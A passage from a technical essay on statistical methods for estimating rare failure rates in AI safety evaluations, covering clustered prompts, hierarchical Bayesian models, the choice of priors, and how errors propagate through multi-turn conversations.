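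Suppose harm rates of 1% and 0.5% seem equally likely at first. If 520 independent prompts produce no failures, the probability of the higher rate falls from 50% to 7%. If the prompts instead come from 20 templates with ρ = 0.1, it falls only to 22%. If the two possible rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the probability of the higher rate falls only to 44%, even when all 520 prompts are independent.

A single failure can also be reassuring. At a harm rate of 1%, 520 prompts would produce about five failures on average, so seeing just one favours a lower rate such as 0.5%. It cuts the odds of 1% against 0.5% by a factor of 6.8 if the prompts are independent, but by a factor of only 1.8 with the 20 templates. When the rates being compared are lower, one failure can instead favour the higher rate. With 520 independent prompts, it raises the odds of 0.1% against 0.05% by a factor of 1.54.

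Kaur also derives a harm rate below which a feasible number of tests provides little evidence. If an evaluator can run at most 100,000 independent trials, observing no failures cannot halve the odds of a harm rate p relative to p/2 when p is below about 0.0014%. Clustering raises this threshold. In the extreme case where the 100,000 trials come from 100 applications that each fail either always or never, the threshold would be about 1.4%.

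### Exact intervals on an effective sample size

Kaur objects to putting n_eff, calculated from a design effect, into the Clopper-Pearson formula, because the formula requires a whole number of independent trials and n_eff is usually not a whole number and does not count trials. In a proposed reporting template, Kaur asks for both the exact interval on the nominal sample and an interval from a method that models the dependence, such as the beta-binomial model or GEE.

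The second recommendation needs qualifying when there are no failures, because no cluster then departs from the fitted rate and GEE cannot give a bound. That leaves the beta-binomial model, for which the evaluator must choose ρ.

Survey statisticians have long done what Kaur advises against. *Confidence intervals for proportions with small expected number of positive counts* (Graubard and Korn, 1998) modifies the exact binomial interval for rare outcomes, such as HIV infection, in national health surveys that sample people in clusters. The method divides the sample size by the design effect, adjusts it further if there are few clusters, and multiplies the result by the observed proportion to get an equivalent number of cases. In limited simulations, the modified interval contained the true proportion more reliably than intervals based on the bell curve, the logit transformation or the Poisson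 distribution.

The Clopper-Pearson interval can be calculated from fractional sample sizes and counts because its limits are percentiles of a beta distribution, which accepts fractional parameters. Franco, Little and colleagues (2018) use such values throughout *Comparative Study of Confidence Intervals for Proportions in Complex Sample Surveys*. The more serious part of Kaur's objection is that the number of failures no longer has a binomial distribution, so the interval loses the guaranteed coverage that "exact" refers to.

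Franco and colleagues tested how much this matters by simulating surveys with clusters and strata (separately sampled parts of the population) and comparing eight kinds of interval, including Clopper-Pearson. When they estimated the design effect directly from the variation between sampled clusters, all eight kinds contained the true proportion too rarely. They also calculated the intervals with the true effective sample size, which real evaluators never know, and concluded that the main problem was the uncertainty in estimating it. Assuming one ρ for the whole population worked better. This assumption is unrealistic, but it made the design effect estimate more stable, which more than made up for any bias.

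The CDC, the US public health agency, describes the Graubard-Korn approach as generally conservative and says it performs well near zero. The Clopper-Pearson formula is conservative when the sample size is known, but Franco and colleagues' results suggest that it can lose this conservatism when the effective sample size is estimated.

Their simulations exclude every sample with an estimated variance of zero, so they do not cover tests without failures. Survey practice has a rule for that case, but it does not correct for clustering. Parker, Talih and Malec (2017), in *National Center for Health Statistics Data Presentation Standards for Proportions*, require the Graubard-Korn interval for complex surveys. With no events, the estimated variance is zero and the effective sample size is undefined, so they use the full sample size. They also require an official to do a statistical review of any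 such estimate before publication, and the estimate may be suppressed as a result.

In the opening example, the rule makes the upper limit of the two-sided 95% interval depend heavily on whether the sample includes one faulty application or none. Each outcome has a 37% chance. With one faulty application, the evaluator sees about 100 failures, the clustered variance implies an effective sample size of about 1,000, and the upper limit is roughly 0.55%, well above the true rate of 0.1%. With none, the evaluator falls back on the full 100,000 queries and gets an upper limit of 0.0037%, which is about 150 times lower even though the population is the same. An evaluator who wants to use an effective sample size after a test with no failures should calculate it from an assumed ρ.

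Samples of model queries can also differ greatly from the surveys used to test these methods. *Confidence intervals for proportions estimated from complex sample designs* raises a similar concern about a 1999 New Zealand gambling survey, which found a pathological gambling rate of 0.5%. That survey had small clusters and very uneven weights, unlike the surveys Graubard and Korn had simulated. The simulated clusters had 10 or 100 members, whereas a single application can send thousands of queries.

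Safety claims also usually depend only on the upper limit. A two-sided interval can contain the true rate 95% of the time even if nearly all of its misses are on one side, because having too few misses on one side offsets having too many on the other. One-sided bounds have no such offset, and *Evaluating alternative one sided coverage intervals for a proportion (2009)* notes that they are harder to construct well because the distribution of estimates is skewed. Good coverage for two-sided intervals in a simulation therefore does not guarantee that the upper limits are high enough.

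### Four flagged prompts out of 328

The Claude 2 result, from Anthropic's July 2023 model card, is an early case of a safety test with very few failures. As Kaur notes, the card counts flagged prompts rather than bad responses, so it gives no failure rate per response. The published counts still bound that rate.

Suppose one bad response out of five was enough to flag a prompt. The rate of bad responses is then at most the rate of flagged prompts, because unflagged prompts have no bad responses, and at least a fifth of that rate, because each flagged prompt has at least one. The exact interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for prompts therefore implies an interval of about 0.07% to 3.09% for responses, whatever the correlation between responses to the same prompt. If a flag instead required three bad responses out of five, unflagged prompts could still have bad responses, and the upper limit would no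 longer hold.

Both intervals treat the prompts as independent. If the prompts shared templates, the design effect could be large, but four flagged prompts make at most six pairs that share a template. That is far too few to estimate ρ, so the evaluator would again have to assume a value. With Kaur's illustrative figures of 25 prompts per template and a ρ of 0.1, the design effect is 3.4. The 328 prompts then count as about 96 independent prompts, and the four flagged prompts as about 1.2. The Graubard-Korn method, without its adjustment for few clusters, gives an interval of about 0.05% to 6% for the rate per prompt. The adjustment would widen the interval, since 328 prompts at 25 per template come from only about 13 templates.

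## Hierarchical models of failure rates

An evaluator can estimate how failure rates vary between clusters if a test produces enough failures, but has to assume this variation if the test produces none. A *hierarchical model* estimates each cluster's failure rate together with the distribution that those rates come from. Like a clustered standard error, it gives an interval for the average rate. It also gives a rate for each cluster and a prediction for untested clusters, but it requires more assumptions.

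### Building the model

Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton (2025), in *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, describe a simple version for benchmarks made up of several tasks. In terms of failures, with "~" meaning "is a draw from", it has three steps:

1. k_c ~ Binomial(m_c, p_c): cluster c has m_c queries, which fail independently at the cluster's own rate p_c.
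2. p_c ~ Beta(a, b): the clusters' rates come from one beta distribution.
3. a ~ Exponential(λ) and b ~ Exponential(λ): the evaluator does not know the shape of that distribution, so a and b have distributions too.

The first two steps are the beta-binomial model. The third is a *prior*, which describes how plausible the evaluator considers different values of a and b before seeing the data. By Bayes' rule, the plausibility of any combination of a, b and cluster rates after seeing the data is proportional to its prior plausibility times the probability of the observed counts under that combination. These updated plausibilities form the *posterior* distribution. The posterior has no simple formula here, so software draws thousands of combinations from it. The middle 95% of the draws for a rate form a 95% *credible interval*, which contains the true rate with 95% probability if the model and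 prior are right.

Suppose an evaluator skips the third step and fixes a and b at 1, which makes every failure rate from 0 to 100% equally plausible for each cluster. A cluster with 25 queries and no failures then has an estimated rate of 1/27, or 3.7%. If the test has 1,000 such clusters, the estimated average is still 3.7%, with a 95% interval of 3.5% to 3.9%, even though none of the 25,000 queries failed. If the evaluator instead treats a and b as unknown, the clean results from 999 clusters are evidence that the last one probably has a low rate too.

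### Partial pooling

Suppose that, after testing many templates, an evaluator knows that their failure rates follow a beta distribution with a = 1 and b = 19. The average rate is 5% and ρ is about 0.048. The estimate for a template with k failures in m queries is

(a + k)/(a + b + m),

which is a weighted average of the template's own rate, k/m, and the population average of 5%. The weight on the template's own rate is m/(a + b + m), so with 20 queries it is one half.

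| Failures in template | Own rate | Exact 95% interval from own queries | Pooled estimate | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 20 | 0% | 0% to 16.8% | 2.5% | 0.1% to 9.0% |
| 3 of 20 | 15% | 3.2% to 37.9% | 10% | 2.9% to 20.9% |
| 300 of 2,000 | 15% | 13.5% to 16.6% | 14.9% | 13.4% to 16.5% |
| Not tested | none | none | 5% | 0.1% to 17.6% |

The model raises the estimated failure rate for the first template and lowers it for the second, an adjustment statisticians call *partial pooling* or *shrinkage*. The estimate for the third template barely changes because that template has so many queries.

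Pooling reduces the average error across templates, but it understates the failure rate of an unusually bad one. If a broken template fails on all 20 of its queries, the formula gives it a rate of only 52.5%. Under this beta distribution, the chance of 20 failures in 20 queries is about one in 69 billion, so the evaluator should conclude that the distribution is wrong. If a and b had to be estimated, the broken template would also change their estimates, and therefore the estimated failure rate of every other template.

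### Beta or logit-normal

The main alternative to the beta distribution is the *logit-normal*. It converts each rate into log-odds, ln[p_c/(1 − p_c)], and assumes that these follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. An average of 5% and a ρ of 0.048 require μ of about −3.3 and σ of about 0.91. The two distributions then have the same mean and variance, but differ at the extremes:

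| Share of templates with a failure rate | Beta | Logit-normal |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.1% | 1.9% | 0.004% |
| below 1% | 17% | 8% |
| above 20% | 1.4% | 1.8% |
| above 30% | 0.11% | 0.36% |
| above 50% | 0.0002% | 0.015% |

The beta distribution can give many clusters failure rates very close to zero, which suits a population where most templates almost never fail. The logit-normal gives few clusters such low rates but makes very high rates more likely. Failure rates above 50% are still rare under the logit-normal here, but roughly 80 times as common as under the beta.

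The beta version has simpler formulas for individual clusters, while the logit-normal is easier to extend. The evaluator can add terms to the log-odds for language, topic or software version, and separate terms for users and templates when these overlap. Models of this kind, called generalised linear mixed models, can separate differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question. NIST applied them to results from 22 language models. A group of models averaged about 83% on two tasks from the benchmark BIG-Bench Hard, one with word problems about tables and one about logical fallacies. Results on the table task were more consistent for each question but varied more between questions. Under the definitions used here, the table task has the higher ρ when the clusters are questions.

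Computational reliability can also decide the choice of distribution. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes software that ends an evaluation once its estimates are precise enough. The software comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. For pass-or-fail scores, Pilditch chose the logit-normal because it was computationally more reliable in simulations.

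### New clusters and a different mix of traffic

In the pooling example, the credible interval for an untested template's failure rate runs from 0.1% to 17.6%. Testing more templates would not narrow it, because the average and spread of the rates are already known and the remaining uncertainty is about where the new template falls within that spread. A clustered standard error measures uncertainty only about the average, so it can't be used to get this interval.

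A hierarchical model can also estimate the failure rate for a mix of traffic that differs from the test. The *operational profile* is the distribution of queries and conditions met in actual use. For a model with clusters, it reduces to a set of weights w_c, the share of real queries that belongs to each cluster, and the overall rate is

p = Σ w_c p_c.

Suppose the first two templates in the table each receive 30% of traffic and untested templates receive the rest. The estimated failure rate is then 0.3 × 2.5% + 0.3 × 10% + 0.4 × 5%, or 5.75%. If all the untested traffic comes from one template, uncertainty about that template contributes 1.9 percentage points to the standard deviation. If the untested traffic is spread evenly over 40 templates, uncertainty about them contributes 0.3 points.

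This calculation assumes that untested templates come from the same distribution as the tested ones, and that high-traffic templates fail no more often than low-traffic ones. If testers chose the templates they were most worried about, 5% is probably too high for the untested ones. If high-traffic templates tend to fail more often, the evaluator can add a term for traffic volume to the log-odds.

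### HiBayES

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), also from the UK AI Security Institute, combines these methods in a software package for AI evaluations. Its models can nest repeated attempts within questions, questions within benchmarks, and benchmarks within broader domains. The package is designed for evaluations with fewer than 20 results, since a single attempt at some agent tasks can cost hundreds of dollars.

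The first example has much more data. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. The hierarchical model estimated its accuracy at 47% for coding (95% interval 44% to 49%) and 84% for reasoning (83% to 85%). The average over all the questions is about 78%, because most of them are reasoning questions. The hierarchical model's overall estimate is about 66%, midway between the accuracies for the two domains.

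Luettgau and colleagues describe the average over questions as an overestimate caused by the unequal numbers of questions. It is an overestimate if coding and reasoning are meant to have equal weight. For a product whose users ask five reasoning questions for every coding question, 78% would be about right and 66% much too low. The two figures differ because they use different weights, and which weights are appropriate depends on the operational profile.

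The priors also need checking. In this example, the prior gives a 95% probability that σ, the spread between domains in log-odds, is below 0.2, but the two domains' estimated log-odds differ by about 1.8. Each domain has over 1,000 questions, so the data easily outweigh the prior. If each domain had only 20 questions and σ were 0.1, a domain's own results would get a weight of only about 5%, and the estimated accuracy would be nearly the same for both. A prior this tight stabilizes estimates from small samples, but it could also hide a real difference. Luettgau and colleagues recommend simulating data from the prior before the analysis, which would reveal this problem.

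Another example uses GAIA, a benchmark of 165 tasks for AI agents, with four language models and ten attempts per task. On most tasks, the attempts either all passed or all failed. A beta-binomial version of the hierarchical model scored better than a binomial version on a standard measure of how well a model would predict new data. However, the prior on the binomial version's task effects made very large differences between tasks implausible, and the gap might have been smaller with a looser prior.

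The paper also proposes declaring two language models equivalent when the narrower of their credible intervals lies entirely inside the wider one. This rule is unsafe with small samples. In the pooling example, the template with three failures in 20 has an interval of 2.9% to 20.9%. A template with 100 failures in 2,000 would have a much narrower interval around 5%, entirely inside the first. Under the rule, the two would count as equivalent, even though the first could easily fail at two or three times the rate of the second.

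The later *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares the same package with the cluster bootstrap. As the amount of data changed, hierarchical estimates of how much reasoning helps on an agent benchmark moved only a quarter as much as the bootstrap estimates. This stability is an advantage if the estimates are close to the truth, but a strong prior would keep them just as stable around a wrong value. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) presents a toolkit for small evaluations. It acknowledges that Bayesian methods are more principled with little data, but uses frequentist methods and leaves a Bayesian version for future work.

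### Clusters inferred from the text of prompts

HiBayES requires the evaluator to label the clusters, but many test sets have no such labels. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues, 2026) infers clusters from the wording of the prompts. A small language model turns each prompt into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. An algorithm then merges the most similar prompts until S clusters remain.

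Nobody knows the right value of S, so it has a prior. For n prompts, B is a draw from a binomial distribution with 50n trials and probability 0.01, and S is the smaller of n and B + 1. Each cluster k has one rate p_k for all its prompts, with a Beta(1, 1) prior, and the overall rate is the equal-weight average

p̄ = (p_1 + … + p_S)/S.

The method draws 10,000 values of S from its prior and weights each draw by how well the resulting clusters explain the outcomes. The outcomes therefore help determine the number of clusters, but only the text determines which prompts the algorithm merges first.

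To check whether prompts cluster at all, Llewellyn and colleagues calculated the Hopkins statistic for 15 sets of prompts. It compares the distances from random points to their nearest prompts, Σu, with the distances from prompts to their nearest neighbours, Σw:

H = Σu/(Σu + Σw).

The statistic would be about 0.5 for randomly scattered prompts and near 1 for tight clusters. It ranged from 0.61 for copyright prompts in HarmBench, a safety benchmark, to 0.90 for world history questions in MMLU, a knowledge benchmark. All the values exceed 0.5, but this is weak evidence of separate clusters. Real prompts occupy only a small part of the space of possible embeddings, so random points can be far from all of them even if the prompts form one continuous cloud. The copyright prompts had the lowest value, yet Llewellyn and colleagues cite them as an example of well-separated groups in a plot of the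 embeddings.

They then tested the model on four sets of 36 to 64 attack prompts from Garak, a security scanner for language models. Pythia-2.8B and Mamba-2.8B, two small language models from 2023 and 2024, each answered every prompt 25 times, and a successful attack counted as a failure. Using the inferred clusters reduced the average prediction error by 4% to 73% compared with simpler models. The clusters also implied that counting every prompt as independent overstates the number of independent prompts by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6.

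This factor is the number of prompts divided by the estimated number of clusters, so it depends on the assumption that all prompts in a cluster have exactly the same failure rate. It also depends on the prior, which Llewellyn and colleagues call relatively diffuse. For the 58 prompts in one of the Garak sets, the prior puts about 95% of its probability on 20 to 41 clusters, which implies a factor of 1.4 to 2.9 before either language model has answered. The factor of 5.6 is well outside that range, so the outcomes must have influenced it. Llewellyn and colleagues found that results changed little under other diffuse priors but did change under particularly informative ones.

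The gains also varied a lot between attacks. They were largest for prompts that try to obtain raw terminal control codes, which can disrupt other software, and smallest for prompts that hide instructions in a translation task. For the control-code attacks, the choice of clusters changed the comparison between the two language models:

| Method | Mamba-2.8B | Pythia-2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| Every prompt independent | 31% (22% to 40%) | 21% (13% to 28%) |
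| Clusters from embeddings | 26% (24% to 28%) | 24% (24% to 24%) |
| Clusters from word counts | 25% (25% to 26%) | 24% (24% to 25%) |
| Clusters labelled by people | 20% (20% to 20%) | 23% (23% to 24%) |

Mamba's failure rate is ten points higher than the other model's in the first row and three points lower in the last. Each method groups the prompts into different clusters and weights every cluster equally, so the average depends on the clustering. None of these averages reflects how often real users send such prompts.

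Clusters labelled by people also predicted the control-code results less accurately than either kind of inferred cluster, for both language models. Similar meaning is therefore an imperfect guide to which prompts fail together, as Ailem and colleagues' results on logical inference also suggest. Prompts with no wording in common can also fail together because they share a source, and a text-based method would put them in separate clusters.

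### Fixed and random clusters

Most intervals in the table become narrower, although correcting for dependence usually widens an interval. For Mamba, clustering by embeddings reduces the width from 18 to 4 percentage points. The main reason is that p̄ is the average rate over only the clusters in the test. Each cluster has many outputs, so its rate has little uncertainty, and so does the average. p̄ does not include other clusters, which could have quite different rates.

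Statisticians call clusters *fixed* if the claim concerns only those clusters, and *random* if they stand for a larger population. The design-effect formula for K clusters and n queries in total can be split into two terms:

Variance = ρp(1 − p)/K + (1 − ρ)p(1 − p)/n.

The first term is the uncertainty from having sampled these clusters and not others. The second is the uncertainty about the rates of the sampled clusters. For fixed clusters only the second applies, and it is smaller than the naive variance p(1 − p)/n whenever ρ is positive. In the earlier sample of 200 templates with 50 queries each, a failure rate of 0.4% and a ρ of 0.05, the standard errors are:

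| Claim | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Naive | 0.063 points |
| Average over these 200 templates | 0.062 points |
| Average over all templates like these | 0.117 points |

The gap is much larger when ρ is high. If a test covers two templates, one that always fails and one that never does, it gives an almost exact estimate of the average failure rate over those two but very little information about the average over all templates.

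For Mamba and the control-code attacks, the naive interval implies that failure rates vary between prompts with a standard deviation of about 35 percentage points. If the rates of 20 clusters varied as much, an interval for all clusters of this kind would extend about 15 points on either side of the estimate. This interval would be wider than the naive one and nearly eight times as wide as the published one.

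Some of the published intervals are narrower than they should be even if the clusters are treated as fixed. With all 58 control-code prompts in a single cluster, Llewellyn and colleagues report a rate of 31% for Mamba, with an interval from 31% to 31%. With 25 outputs for each prompt, their statistical model as described should give an interval of about 29% to 33%. The published intervals may reflect only the error from using a finite number of simulated draws.

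The reductions in prediction error were also measured on known clusters. Llewellyn and colleagues held back a fifth of the prompts at a time for testing, and used the human labels to spread each cluster across the five parts. Most held-back prompts were therefore similar to some of the prompts used to fit the model. The results show that clustering improves predictions for new prompts from known clusters, but not whether it would do so for prompts from unfamiliar clusters.

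Treating clusters as fixed is often the right choice. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) evaluates agents that operate software. Its bootstrap resamples the test scenarios within each application but not the applications themselves, which is right for a claim about those applications. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) estimates how a language model's answers vary on a fixed set of prompts, and leaves generalising to other prompts for future work. NIST's results show that the choice can change the conclusion, since two language models can differ significantly on a benchmark's own questions but not on the wider population of similar questions.

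Estimates for a deployed model often need both fixed and random client effects. An evaluator could treat the 29 clients that sent 90% of requests in the Alibaba log as fixed, with a separate rate for each, and the thousands of small clients as random. The estimate would then include no uncertainty from sampling the large clients, which is appropriate as long as those clients keep using the model.

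### HIP-LLM

With few failures, the estimates can depend heavily on the prior. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, respond by using a whole set of priors. Their method, HIP-LLM, divides a language model's uses into domains, such as coding and reasoning, and each domain into subdomains. Within a domain, each subdomain's success rate θ comes from a shared beta distribution,

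θ ~ Beta(μν, (1 − μ)ν),

where μ is the average success rate and ν, equal to a + b, measures how closely the subdomains resemble each other. In terms of the intra-cluster correlation, ρ = 1/(ν + 1). The parameter μ has a beta prior and ν a gamma prior. The evaluator gives a range for each of the four numbers that define these priors, and the method reports the lowest and highest results that the ranges allow.

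The paper illustrates the idea with a coin that lands heads three times in ten flips. With a Beta(α, β) prior, the estimated chance of heads is (3 + α)/(10 + α + β). If α and β can each be anything from 1 to 3, the estimate ranges from 0.29 to 0.43. The paper gives a range of 0.31 to 0.38, which leaves out the most extreme combinations.

The paper makes a similar slip in its advice on expressing expert opinion. For an expert who believes the average success rate is between 0.8 and 0.9, it suggests a Beta(a, b) prior with a from 8 to 18 and b from 2 to 4. This set includes priors the expert would reject, such as a = 8 and b = 4, which gives an average of 0.67, because separate ranges for a and b can't express a belief about their ratio.

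HIP-LLM explicitly includes the operational profile in its model, with one set of weights for subdomains and another for domains. In its tests, GPT-4o answered 90.9% of yes-or-no questions about short passages correctly, but only 55.2% of multiple-choice questions from school reading exams. If 90% of reasoning traffic resembled the yes-or-no questions and 10% the exam questions, the failure rate would be about 13%. With the proportions reversed, it would be 41%. For Claude Haiku 3.5, which scored 88.3% and 85.9%, the same change would raise the failure rate only from 12% to 14%. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues had no usage data, so they used benchmark sizes as weights, but warned against doing so for a real deployment.

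The method assumes that tasks are independent draws from the operational profile, each run in a fresh session with no memory of earlier tasks. A task can contain several related prompts, but the paper excludes agents whose tasks depend on earlier ones. Tasks in separate sessions can still share a faulty template, and the hierarchical model would need another level for templates to account for that.

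HIP-LLM also treats domains as independent, on the grounds that skill at coding reveals little about skill at law. But a misconfigured server or a biased judge would raise the measured failure rates of both. Each domain in the tests had only two subdomains, so the data contained little information about ν, and the prior largely determined how strongly the model pooled the subdomains.

### When the prior decides the answer

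Longjohn and colleagues give an example in which a hierarchical model detects a difference that the bootstrap misses. Language models A and B answer questions on three tasks. On the first, with 200 questions, A gets 50% right and B gets 57.5%. On the other two, with 10,000 and 20,000 questions, both get exactly 50%. The bootstrap interval for A's average accuracy minus B's runs from −5.9 to +1.0 percentage points. The hierarchical model's interval runs from −2.1 to −0.3 points, which correctly indicates that B is more accurate on average.

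However, the prior in this example gives each language model the equivalent of about 4,000 earlier answers, centred on 50% correct for A and 52.5% for B, so it favours B before either has answered a question. As a result, B's estimates are higher even on the two tasks where the models' scores are identical. Favouring B is legitimate if the prior reflects real evidence from earlier tests, but the conclusion still depends partly on the prior.

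A prior can have this effect unintentionally. Longjohn and colleagues set λ to 1/10,000 in their analysis of an image benchmark, to allow a wide range of values for a and b. Both then have a prior mean of 10,000, and because ρ = 1/(a + b + 1), the prior probability that ρ exceeds 0.01 is only about one in 20,000. Thousands of results per task can outweigh this prior, but on a test with a few dozen scattered failures, it could make the credible interval almost as narrow as the naive one.

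The priors in HiBayES could cause a different error if an evaluator used them for rare failures. Its examples give the overall log-odds a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, which suits benchmark scores between about 12% and 88%. In the simplest case, a single group of 1,000 independent queries with no failures, the most probable log-odds under this prior correspond to a failure rate of 0.52%, which is above the rule of three's upper bound of 0.3%. With the standard deviation of 1.5 that Pilditch uses, the figure is 0.26%. Changing the prior halves the estimate from the same data, so neither figure is much evidence about the language model.

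Beta priors have the same problem in a simpler form. After n independent queries with no failures, the estimated rate is a/(a + b + n), which is nearly proportional to a. If 1,000 queries produce no failures, changing a from 1 to 0.1 with b fixed at 1 lowers the estimate from 0.1% to 0.01%. Using a set of priors, as HIP-LLM does, would at least show readers this tenfold range.

Pilditch's software includes a safeguard against stopping a test before it has found rare events. When the estimated score is below 1%, the software multiplies the width of the credible interval by five before comparing it with the target. With a target of five percentage points, as in the main experiment, testing would continue until the real width was below one point. One point is still ten times a failure rate of 0.1%. The safeguard applies only to scores near zero, so an evaluator looking for rare failures must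 score failures as 1 and passes as 0. With the opposite scoring, a language model that rarely fails has a score near 100%, and the software stops early.

### Clusters in the tail

More data would reduce the influence of the prior on the average rate. The shape of the distribution at high failure rates is harder to learn, because few clusters have such rates. In the earlier comparison, 0.11% of templates have failure rates above 30% under the beta distribution and 0.36% under the logit-normal. A sample of 200 templates has an 80% chance of containing none of these under the beta and a 49% chance under the logit-normal. Seeing none is therefore only slight evidence for the beta, even though the two distributions differ about 80-fold in the share of templates that fail more than half the time. With 20 queries per template, an evaluator could not easily distinguish the two distributions at low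 failure rates either, because templates with failure rates of 0.1% and 1% both usually produce no failures.

A real population may fit neither distribution. If one in 500 templates always fails and the rest fail on about 0.1% of queries, the overall failure rate is about 0.3%. A sample of 200 templates would probably include none that always fail. Either distribution, fitted to such a sample, would give an overall rate of about 0.1%. The evaluator could add a separate group of always-failing templates to the hierarchical model, but if the sample contains none, the estimated size of that group depends on the prior and on the number of templates tested.

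## Dependence within conversations and agent runs

The methods so far ignore the order of queries within a cluster. In a conversation, order matters because each output becomes part of the next input. Suppose a coding assistant writes code that reads the date 03/04 as 4 March when the user meant 3 April. The code stays in the conversation, and if the user then asks for a chart and a summary, the assistant will probably base both on it.

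In an *agent run*, a model carries out a task in steps, such as commands and web searches, and reads the result of each step before choosing the next, so an early mistake can spread to later steps, as it can in a conversation. With enough conversations or runs, a standard error clustered on them is valid whatever the pattern of dependence inside them. But that pattern determines how many conversations contain a failure, how failures build up as a conversation gets longer, and whether starting again would help.

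### Conversations that go wrong early

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) split each of 600 instructions, for tasks such as coding and school mathematics, into pieces. In one version of the test, the model received the whole instruction at once. In another, a simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn. Each of 15 models attempted every instruction ten times in each version, which produced over 200,000 simulated conversations.

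Models scored 39% lower on average when they received the instruction in pieces over several turns. When they received the same pieces as a single list, they kept 95% of their original score, so the rewording explains little of the drop. Laban and Hayashi found that models tend to guess at missing details, propose a full answer too early and then rely on it.

In a further test on four of the six tasks, the simulated user restated everything in one last message. GPT-4o then scored 76.6 out of 100, compared with 59.1 without the restatement and 90.9 when a list of the same information was the only message. The user's last message contained all the information both with the restatement and with the list alone, so the 14-point gap between those two scores comes from the earlier turns.

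Laban and Hayashi attribute most of the overall drop to "unreliability", the gap between a model's 90th- and 10th-percentile scores over ten attempts at one instruction. This gap more than doubled, but it does not measure dependence between turns. On tasks marked right or wrong, the gap is 100 points whenever two to eight of the ten attempts succeed, so it would widen even if each instruction had a lower, fixed chance of success. Each score is also for a whole conversation, so the scores do not give the chance that a turn fails after an earlier one has failed.

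Newer models still do worse over several turns. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation* (2026), which tests question answering with retrieved documents, GPT-5.6 Luna scored highest in both formats but still lost 5.4 points on average in one version of the multi-turn test. The loss was statistically significant in 28 of 35 combinations of retrieval method and dataset. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) uses real patients' questions and follow-ups. GPT-5's average score fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on the next, and GPT-4o's fell from 58.2 to 50.2. Follow-up questions may be harder, so these declines do not prove that earlier failures cause later ones.

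In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) attribute the problem to a gap between what users mean and what models take them to mean, rather than to a lack of ability. Failures would be correlated under either explanation, because a misunderstanding in the first turn can affect every later one.

### Changing what the model has already said

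Researchers can test whether earlier outputs cause later failures by changing those outputs while keeping the user's messages the same. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* with a simple task. The model receives a dictionary that gives each word a number. In each turn, the user names a word and the model adds its number to a running total. A turn counts as correct if the model adds the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so one error does not automatically make every later turn a failure.

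A model that was right 99% of the time on every turn would have an even chance of completing about 69 turns without an error. Qwen3-32B was nearly perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns fewer than half of its attempts were still error-free.

Sinha and colleagues then replaced the models' earlier answers with invented ones, some of them wrong, and measured accuracy on turn 100. Even with a correct history, smaller models did worse than on their first turn, so the length of the conversation explains part of the decline. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers in the history rose, an effect Sinha and colleagues call *self-conditioning*. This also happened in models with over 200 billion parameters, which were nearly perfect when the history was correct.

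Qwen3 models that reason before answering did not show this effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong, possibly because their reasoning did not refer back to those answers. Removing older turns reduced the effect in models that do not reason first. The strength of the dependence can therefore change with a model's settings, and an estimate made with reasoning on may not apply with it off.

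Adding numbers is a narrow task, so Sinha and colleagues also read descriptions of failed agent runs from three benchmarks. They judged that about 20%, 33% and 48% of the failures in the respective benchmarks resembled self-conditioning. These figures show that agents often repeat mistakes in failed runs, but measuring how much an early mistake raises the chance of failure would require a comparison with successful runs.

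Other experiments suggest that models also repeat the content of an error. In *Pigeonholing* (2026), mistakes planted in the conversation cut performance by 10% to 62%, and models that answered wrongly often gave the planted answer. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) studies small models that act as agents and repeat a tool call they have just seen fail. Clearing the conversation would remove the bad example, but also the error message that explains what went wrong.

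Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, edited the conversation history in more realistic tasks. They ran Laban and Hayashi's test on five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, then reran 2,973 of the conversations with the word "Acknowledged" in place of every earlier model response. Final scores rose by an average of 2.7 points out of 100. In a subset of 264 conversations, scores rose by 6.9 points with the single word and by 6.8 points when they repeated it to match the length of the original response. Shorter conversations therefore do not explain the gain.

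The average is small partly because earlier responses can help as well as harm. Li and colleagues also replaced one response at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly. Most replacements made no difference, but in 64% of the conversations at least one improved the result. In 48% of the 157 conversations marked right or wrong, at least one replacement turned failure into success.

Some of those reversals may have come from running the model again. Li and colleagues used the setting meant to minimise randomness, but Laban and Hayashi found that GPT-4o's results still varied considerably between attempts at that setting. Li and colleagues tested about six replacements per conversation. If each rerun had a 10% chance of success whatever the replacement, 47% of conversations with six reruns would have at least one success. The average effects in the larger replay are better evidence, because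 Li and colleagues did not select those conversations for having failed.

### A two-state Markov model

The simplest model of this kind of dependence is a *Markov chain* with two states, success and failure, in which the chance of failure depends only on the previous outcome. Let a be the chance of failure after a success and b the chance after a failure. In the long run, the share of turns that fail, p, satisfies p = (1 − p)a + pb, so

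p = a/(1 + a − b).

If a is 0.1% and b is 50%, the long-run failure rate is 0.2%. Each failure has a 50% chance of being the last in its streak, so the average streak is 1/(1 − b) = 2 failures long.

Let λ = b − a, here 0.499. Two successive outcomes have correlation λ, and outcomes k turns apart have correlation λᵏ. Adding up the covariances over a long session multiplies the variance of the failure count by

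1 + 2(λ + λ² + λ³ + …) = (1 + λ)/(1 − λ),

which is about 3. For conversations of 20 turns the factor is 2.8, because turns near the start and end have fewer neighbours.

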